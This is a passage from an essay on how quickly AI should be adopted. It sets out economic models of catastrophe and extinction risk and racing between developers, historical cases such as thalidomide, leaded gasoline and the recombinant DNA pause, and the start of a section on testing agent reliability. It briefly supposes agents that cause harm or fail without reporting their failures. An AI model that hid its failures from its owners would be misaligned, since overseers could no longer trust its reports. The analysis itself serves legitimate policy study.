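Sectors where the possible damage is small switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it usually speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume damage grows with capability, as when software that writes more convincing text can also write more convincing disinformation. The other is that fast growth puts more of the total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it compared with a permanent loss.

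The size of this effect depends on how far the growth rate is below the discount rate ρ, the rate at which the planner marks down future gains and losses. A permanent yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g). Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the present value of the loss is about 71, and at 3.8% it is 500.

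The illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner would put the chance that one is still coming at about 8%, and after 40 years at about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

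These dates are much less certain than the reasoning behind them. The 60-year path assumes a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, and when the two are that close, small changes in either have enormous effects. The result also reverses if the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's benefits there, in which case faster improvement justifies faster adoption. This is probably true of many uses of today's agents. For example, an agent that drafts sales emails would have to fail very badly before the damage to a firm exceeded the agent's total benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may also be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

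The point about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch too early. Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order, because those that do the most harm to society may lose the least themselves. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A tax that differs by sector could correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler rule would let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others from using the technology until a set date. Under this rule, AI agents would be allowed to book travel well before they were allowed to run a power grid.

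### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns at the same speed even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people learn by using the technology instead. His model has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible use that the planner allows, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses the technology.

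Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the planner gives the second period 95% of the weight of the first. If people learn nothing from using AI, the planner should allow it when the probability of harm is below 25%. If people can find out whether AI is harmful by using it, and can then stop, Gans's equation raises the limit to (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39%, where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. The planner may therefore allow AI despite expecting a loss in the first period, because the knowledge gained can outweigh that loss.

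If people can't stop using the AI once they start, the planner should allow full use immediately only when the probability of harm is below about 15%. Above that, the planner should start with partial use. Even a planner who would otherwise reject the technology may allow a little use to learn more about it, as long as the probability of harm isn't too high.

The earlier example shows when such a trial is better than waiting. Suppose a year of laboratory testing would catch a real danger only 30% of the time. Waiting is then worth 11, slightly less than releasing now. The company could instead release the agent to 5% of its customers, which would cause 5% of the harm of a full release if the agent is dangerous. If these customers' experience reveals a real danger 80% of the time, and the company can then withdraw the agent, the trial is worth about 15.8.

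Laboratory testing is still better than a trial if it is good enough. When testing is certain to find the danger, waiting is worth 18, while even a perfect trial is worth only about 17.7 because the agent harms some customers before the company withdraws it.

The trial also has to keep the possible harm small. If the company gives 5% of its customers a model that they can copy, or if the agent's harm can spread beyond them, the trial may cause the whole loss before the company learns of the danger. The trial's value then falls to about 8.2, which is worse than releasing to everyone now and getting the full early benefit.

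Small trials can also miss rare faults. Among 5,000 customers, a fault that affects one customer in a thousand is almost certain to appear, but one that affects one in a million has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing. And if the chance of discovery is merely proportional to the share of customers, as Gans assumes, a 5% release in the example is worth only 8.7, and the company would do best to begin with about two thirds of its customers rather than a small trial. The case for starting small therefore depends on harms appearing early.

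Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. They work less well for technologies that change how people behave. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change how people treat each other once everyone uses it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms can be found while the damage can still be limited. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

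The law can also make companies pay for harms that are discovered only once a technology is in use. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that such liability often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. But liability may also discourage innovation. Gans also cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on implants after a possible extension of product liability. Liability is also inadequate for the worst catastrophes, because a company couldn't pay for one that destroyed both it and its customers.

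### The cost of delay

In the example, the loss from waiting a year was at most 4. It could be far larger if AI made people several times richer or cured major diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs benefits of that size against the chance of human extinction.

Suppose that each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. One more year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v is less than g, so society should stop when

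v = g/δ.

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, the risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss rises to 12%, and society should not start at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but they show how easily the answer can change within the range that experts consider possible.

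As AI makes people richer, v rises because another year of life becomes more valuable and another dollar becomes less valuable. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

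Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and risk aversion is 1. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

In a second model, all the risk comes at once when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI would still be worthwhile under Jones's calculation. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

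| Relative risk aversion | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more extinction risk than rapid growth does, because money can improve their lives only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so a person can weigh a chance of dying early directly against a chance of living longer.

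Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, since survivors can rebuild and have children. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, pausing came out better in some cases where it previously had not.

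Bostrom, who warned about black-ball inventions, puts more weight on the harm from delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%.

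Almost all of that figure comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is today's risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk today is 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. If research removes half of it each year, the wait is about four years, because the work is soon done. If research removes only 1% a year, the formula says to launch at once, since people would die faster than the risk fell.

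The formula also implies that the risk people should accept at launch depends on the death rates and the speed of safety research, not on how dangerous the technology was at the start. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%, but if it removes half, they should wait until the risk falls to about 3%. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the future speed of safety research, which nobody knows.

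In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system, the best policy in the model is to launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date beforehand. Old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones.

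In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favors speed in the early stage and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work to less careful countries, but he says his models don't imply any particular policy.

The most important omission from Bostrom's models is future generations, whose interests he leaves for later work. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a ten-year delay would harm them very little. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, giving the future nearly full weight pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change pushes the acceptable risk above 90%, because so many future people would live longer. No single figure from the model deserves much trust, because changing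 one assumption can move the answer that far.

### Why competitors release too early

A single planner can choose the best date, but companies choose separately. Suppose two firms have built nearly identical versions of the agent in the example, and a year of testing would certainly reveal any danger. If both wait, or both release now, they split the market. If only one releases now, it takes the whole market. Any harm falls equally on both.

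| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −5, B gets 16.6 |
| **Firm A releases now** | A gets 16.6, B gets −5 | A gets 5.8, B gets 5.8 |

If B waits, A gets 16.6 by releasing and 9 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5.8 by releasing and loses 5 by waiting. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 5.8 each, although both would have preferred the 9 they would each get if both waited. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

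Making firms pay for harm doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A firm that released alone and bore the entire loss would still expect 11.6, more than the 9 it would get if both waited. The larger incentive here is the market share gained by releasing first. If that share were only 60%, the early firm would get about 8, and neither would want to break an agreement to wait. But a firm that expected its rival to break the agreement would still do better by releasing too, so each would need a way to check on the other.

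*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is its probability of avoiding disaster. Teams may dislike losing to each other, and Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this dislike enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

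If the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If e and μ are both 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, the probability falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth the risk.

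Information can make the race more dangerous. When the two hostile teams each know their own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays at 67% when each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader with a rival close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and agree to slow down.

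The model fits a race for a single decisive prize much better than it fits the market for coding agents or driverless taxis. Several companies sell these products at the same time, and customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing. The model also leaves out governments, which could punish a team for cutting corners.

Better safety methods may not be enough to make such races safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. If a new method makes AI somewhat safer, they may launch sooner because of it.

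### Where the models disagree, and what people can measure

Acemoglu and Lensman's model favors slow adoption partly because its planner can learn about the technology without using it, whereas Gans's favors faster adoption because its planner can't. Companies could help settle which assumption better fits AI agents by recording when each serious fault came to light and whether tests before release had found it, missed it or not covered it. Waiting would be more attractive if most faults appeared in testing, but if most appeared only once customers were using the agents, small trials would be better, provided the company could end them in time.

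A company can also measure part of that ability by withdrawing an agent as an exercise and timing how long the work takes to resume without it. Market shares can show how much a firm gains by releasing first, and that gain largely determines whether competitors are racing.

Researchers can measure some benefits of AI, such as hours saved, crashes avoided or patients treated, but the models depend on benefits that nobody has yet seen. Acemoglu and Lensman take their growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual growth. Jones assumes a deliberately generous growth rate of 10% a year, and Bostrom assumes lifespans of 1,400 years.

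The safety gained from a year of work on AI is harder to measure. Testers can track how often a known fault appears in successive models, but they can't track faults they haven't thought of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated how much extra time would help, though his estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement. Economists have begun to study this uncertainty directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) connects that work with how computing power is divided. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers the rewards and common dangers that developers face.

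Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, and double it to include lesser disasters. Jones assumes his figures, and Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%. For a coding agent, a firm could replace much of this guesswork with its records of past failures. The models are least reliable for superintelligence, where the stakes are highest, because no such records exist.

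Some of the remaining inputs are value judgments. Surveys can measure how much risk people would take for a richer or longer life and whether they care about future generations, but they can't show how much weight those generations should have, or whether a company may take the risk on behalf of people who would refuse it.

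## What happened when earlier technologies were released early, delayed or withdrawn

Economists have to guess how long people will take to notice a new technology's harms and how long they will then take to act. For older technologies, we can measure these delays. They range from months to most of a century, so any comparison depends heavily on which technology one picks.

### Choosing a comparison

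Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). Comparing AI to a dangerous drug already assumes that the harm is severe and hidden, while comparing it to electricity assumes that people will manage it.

Disasters are also easier to remember than releases that went well. Companies in the 1950s sold many drugs after little testing, and few people now remember the ones that harmed nobody. A list of disasters therefore can't show how often an early release ends badly.

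Nuclear technology is among the most popular comparisons for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that make this comparison and found that they drew on very different parts of nuclear history, including wartime secrecy, arms treaties and the inspection of power plants. She argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as an attempt to lock in America's lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage might fail for the same reason.

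That is a fair defense, but Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history for lessons about AI, so she was unlikely to find many whose authors thought the exercise useless. She also reports a limitation that applies to every case below, which is that nobody can rerun history to see what a different decision would have done.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide as Contergan in November 1957 and, with little basis, advertised it as completely harmless. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, mice survived enormous doses largely because their bodies absorbed so little of the drug, and the company's researchers never measured how much reached the blood. Nobody tested it on pregnant animals. More careful testing was possible at the time. The developer of meprobamate, a competing sedative, had dosed rats for 15 months, mated them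 and examined their young.

The first warnings about thalidomide concerned nerve damage. Pharmacists and doctors reported side effects to its maker, Grünenthal, from April 1959, and in October a neurologist asked the company about three patients with damaged nerves. Grünenthal answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice". In 1961, after doctors had linked the drug to at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, the company took steps to make it prescription-only.

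The first child with thalidomide's characteristic deformities was born in December 1956, before the drug went on sale as Contergan. The father worked for its manufacturer, Grünenthal, and had brought samples home to his wife. Doctors described isolated cases of severely shortened limbs from 1959. In August 1961 one pediatrician found Contergan in five of 20 family histories but dismissed the connection because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely without such births. Another pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, wrote to the company on November 16, 1961, and thalidomide was off the German and British markets by the end of the month.

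In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had become suspicious after only three births in five weeks, and his hospital stopped using the drug that June. He told the distributor's Australian representatives, but his warning did not reach the London office until November 21.

Thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children born in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Withdrawing the drug stopped new cases quickly but could not undo the harm to those children, many of whom now have early arthritis and heart disease. Doctors still use the drug to treat leprosy and some cancers, with strict checks for pregnancy. But in Brazil some leprosy patients shared their tablets, and more children were born with the same malformations.

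The United States avoided most of the birth defects caused by thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was worried by reports of nerve damage and refused to approve the drug. Even so, doctors gave it to nearly 20,000 Americans in what the company called clinical testing, and at least 17 affected children were born.

Kelsey's delay, often cited as proof that waiting works, succeeded partly because thalidomide was already being sold in Germany, Britain and Australia, where the harm to patients provided the evidence against it. If every country had held the drug back without further tests, nobody would have discovered the harm. But an animal test could have revealed it. Within five months of the withdrawal, the British distributor's chief pharmacologist had produced the same kind of deformity in rabbits. The choice of animal would have mattered,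 because mice are less sensitive to the drug and rats often lose affected fetuses before birth.

### Leaded gasoline

Thalidomide caused deformities so rare that a few cases were enough to alarm a good doctor, whereas lead in gasoline did a little harm to nearly everyone, and no doctor could have identified its victims by looking at them.

Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant became delirious, and six died. Another 11 died at General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that many experts warned about the effects on public health at a one-day federal hearing in 1925.

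The hearing led the manufacturer to suspend sales, and a government committee spent several months examining about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. It also asked for longer studies, which the government never carried out. A study lasting a few months could look for acute poisoning in adults, but it was far too short to discover what small doses do to children over many years. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how industry ignored the early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it. From 1930 to 1976 about 90% of American gasoline contained lead.

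Governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Most rich countries had banned it by the 1980s, but almost all poorer ones were still using it in 2002, and the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The United Nations estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year (Air Quality News, *The use of leaded petrol has come to an official end*). In the United States, it took two years to get lead into gasoline and about 60 to get it out, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998).

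The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as companies removed lead from gasoline and food cans. But the damage lead had done to the brains of people who grew up exposed to it was permanent.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that could multiply.

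Berg's group had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal rules in June 1976 and could withhold grants from universities that broke them. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

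The agency relaxed the rules in stages from the end of the 1970s, as evidence came in. In one experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

Several things made the pause easy to keep. It lasted about seven months, covered a narrow set of experiments, and led up to a meeting where scientists expected to set the conditions for resuming. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public money. There was also little to sell yet, as the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, didn't go on sale until 1982.

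*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to halt the training of frontier models, argues that voluntary measures can help countries start to coordinate but won't be enough when the economic and political rewards for breaking them are so large. The comparison with recombinant DNA supports that view, because AI companies already have paying customers. Berg's 1974 letter, which called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, would probably have had much less effect if a dozen companies had been selling recombinant insulin at the time.

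Nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm. The lack of accidents since then could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never any danger. Either way, the seven-month delay did little harm, and scientists used it to agree on precautions they could test and later loosen.

### Drugs that came late

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. This was an odd response, since Kelsey had kept thalidomide out under the older law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients as much worse off as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending would have. The physician William Wardell was meanwhile comparing the medicines available in Britain and the United States, and the dispute over the law's effects became known as the "drug lag" debate.

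Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that many of the missing ones might have been useless. A federal review later found that about 1,000 of some 3,400 products already on sale were ineffective. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where rules were looser, though the decline was smaller. Peltzman was probably right that the law kept out some good drugs, but part of the decline had other causes.

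A second change in the law allowed a fairer comparison. From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterward, although the FDA disputed their data. Philipson's figures support faster approval, but they leave out harmful drugs that stayed on the market.

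### Nuclear power and the deaths from coal

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which caution may have killed people, because the coal plants that ran instead polluted the air. Published estimates of the deaths vary widely. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, puts the loss at between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year in the countries that held back. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if its costs had kept falling and its use had kept growing as they did in the early years.

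Much of the difference comes from what each assumes would have happened without the caution. Lang extends the trends of the 1950s and 1960s for decades. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, argue that American reactors were in financial trouble anyway. By September 1974, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, and 14 months later they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected.

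A supporter of nuclear power can answer that regulation was one reason the plants cost so much. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in American construction costs. It also argues that opposition did lasting damage because fewer plants were built, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. If so, some of the "economic" causes that Hansen and Tickner describe were partly the result of caution.

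Germany provides firmer evidence because it closed reactors it had already built, so measuring the effect doesn't require guessing what new ones would have cost. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. That is a lot of deaths for one country, but far too few to confirm Lang's estimate of millions.

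### How often are early warnings wrong?

Single cases can support either side, so some researchers have tried to collect them systematically. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards. It dates the first reports of injuries from radiation to 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and the warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, to 1974.

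All the case studies in that volume were of warnings that people ignored. Someone who searches backward from a known disaster will usually find a person who warned of it, but to judge how seriously to take a new warning, one also needs to know how many earlier warnings were not followed by harm. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

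Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume, published in 2013. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts in universities, industry and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't real.

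Only four of the 88 passed. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive American forests. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the others, the government had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

The four false alarms were saccharin, which the United States required companies to label as a possible cause of cancer; irradiated food, which American regulators were slow to allow; a corn disease that officials wrongly expected to return in 1971; and swine flu.

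The 1976 decision to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu looked sensible when officials made it. That January, a new strain had infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one of them, and every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for the vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The program caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have let officials decide later whether to use it. The advisory committee never properly discussed the idea, and the few members who considered it during a break thought that distribution would take too long.

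Outcomes can mislead people about AI in the same way. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That is useful evidence about the models released since then, but it doesn't show that the signatories were wrong to worry, just as a harmless flu season doesn't show that Ford was wrong to prepare.

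The count by Hansen and Tickner doesn't support their broad conclusion that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings and that the fear of them is misplaced. The 88 cases came largely from a few critics of regulation, so the count shows that those critics chose poor examples, not that only 5% of precautions are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also excludes what Peltzman complained about. It leaves out rules that reduce a real risk but whose drawbacks far outweigh that benefit, and restrictions on things whose safety remains uncertain.

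They also describe an alternative to either banning a technology or leaving it alone. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can form chemicals that cause cancer. American officials made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals.

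### Technologies that people declined

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has been looking for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. A case counts if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading. They have investigated three and list 11 more as plausible, including fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

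Three examples are nuclear power, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Scientists and activists have opposed the spraying so effectively that even small experiments are rare. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier.

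These examples disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are weak evidence of how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers were looking for restraint and chose which cases to study. Their figures are also rough. The list puts the lives lost for lack of challenge trials at between 100,000 and a million, while the accompanying essay says "many thousands". A reader of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, an earlier version of the essay, objected that the claim about vaccines made the other points hard to appreciate.

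AI Impacts itself raises a more serious doubt. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people, but the company that builds the reactor can't charge them for it. If nobody stood to make much money, holding back took less willpower than the totals suggest. AI Impacts expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture.

The case studies help explain why restraint lasts. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Restraint can also prolong itself by discouraging research. For example, opponents of geoengineering to cool the planet point out that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition is one reason nobody has done the experiments.

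### From tablets and reactors to agents

Agents differ from all these technologies in how people copy them, who can stop them and how their harm appears.

| Technology | Making another copy | Who can stop it | How harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A factory makes each tablet | A few companies and many national regulators | Rare, striking deformities, months after a dose |
| Leaded gasoline | Refineries treat every batch | Many governments, one by one | Small losses across whole populations |
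| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Bacteria multiply, but few people had the skills | A small group of laboratories and their funders | Nobody knew |
| Nuclear reactor | Years of work and billions of dollars | National regulators | Rare accidents that everyone hears about |
| Agent run by its developer | Almost free, on the developer's computers | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Depends on the task |
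| Agent with open weights | Almost free, on anyone's computers | Everyone who has a copy | Depends on the task, and nobody collects all the reports |

A developer that runs its own agent can withdraw it more completely than Grünenthal could withdraw thalidomide, which remained in medicine cabinets and in Spanish pharmacies for years. The same central control also lets one faulty update reach every customer in an afternoon. A developer loses this control when it releases a model's weights openly, and Hatz notes that open weights have no direct counterpart in nuclear technology.

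The number of actors matters most for restraint by agreement. In 1974 a single letter could reach nearly everyone able to do recombinant DNA experiments. For AI, the closest equivalent is the small number of organizations that can afford to train frontier models. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme that relies on there being so few. Governments would track chip production and move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, but people could keep running existing models. AI Impacts warns that a data center training a new model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognize.

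AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something people already know how to make. People already know how to make ordinary agents, but they may not yet know how to make systems that can design their own successors. A reader objected on LessWrong that politicians will find AI harder to restrain than nuclear power, because a company can train an AI system and put it to use within a year, and recover its costs a few years later.

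How quickly people notice harm from an AI agent depends on the agent's job. People notice a crash or a deleted database at once, and the robotaxi company Cruise lost its California permits within weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Other possible harms are gradual, like those of leaded gasoline. If programmers who rely on agents slowly lose the ability to check the agents' work, the decline won't show up in any single day's records. A six-month pause wouldn't reveal it either, just as the 1925 pause in leaded gasoline sales didn't reveal what lead did to children. Researchers would have to measure programmers' skills before agents became common and follow the programmers for years.

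AI developers can look for harm much faster than doctors could with thalidomide in 1961. McBride had only the case notes of three pregnancies, and his warning took five months to reach London. A company that runs its own agent can search millions of its sessions in a day. But Grünenthal, which made thalidomide, also had reports of side effects, and it denied them. Developers' records will protect the public only if people outside the company can see them too.

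## Controlled tests of whether AI agents are ready for the work they are given

Researchers can test whether an AI agent is ready for a job by giving it realistic work in a setting where its mistakes harm nobody, then grading what it does. This is the nearest equivalent to the test on pregnant rabbits that could have revealed the danger of thalidomide before anyone sold it. Researchers ran many such tests of AI agents in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. One agent solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. But when six leading models tried the everyday work of a research group, none met the standard that the group sets for its staff. The tests differ in how clearly the work is defined and in what counts as success.

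### Succeeding once, succeeding every time and failing safely

Suppose the online shop has its agent attempt the same checkout repair three times, each time from the same faulty code. If one attempt works, the agent can make the repair. If all three work, the owner has some reason to let it make such repairs alone. If an attempt fails, the agent might report that it couldn't find the fault, or it might publish a change that charges every customer twice.

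One success in several attempts can be enough when somebody checks the work before it takes effect. If the shop's programmer needs an hour to check a repair that would take her eight hours to make, the agent saves her time as long as it succeeds more than once in eight attempts and she catches every bad repair. She can't take back an email after a customer has read it, so an agent that sends emails unsupervised has to get every one right.

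*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, borrows from engineers who build safety-critical systems and divides reliability into four parts:

- consistency, meaning that the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task;
- robustness, meaning that its work gets worse gradually, not all at once, when conditions change;
- predictability, meaning that it can recognize when it is likely to fail;
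- safety, which depends on how much harm its failures do.

The paper argues that making agents more capable doesn't necessarily make them more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately. An agent with higher average accuracy can be the worse choice. Suppose one agent fails 10 jobs in 100 and reports none of the failures, while another fails 20 but reports 18 of them. The first agent is more accurate, but it leaves its owner with ten unreported failures instead of two.

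### Errors over a hundred steps

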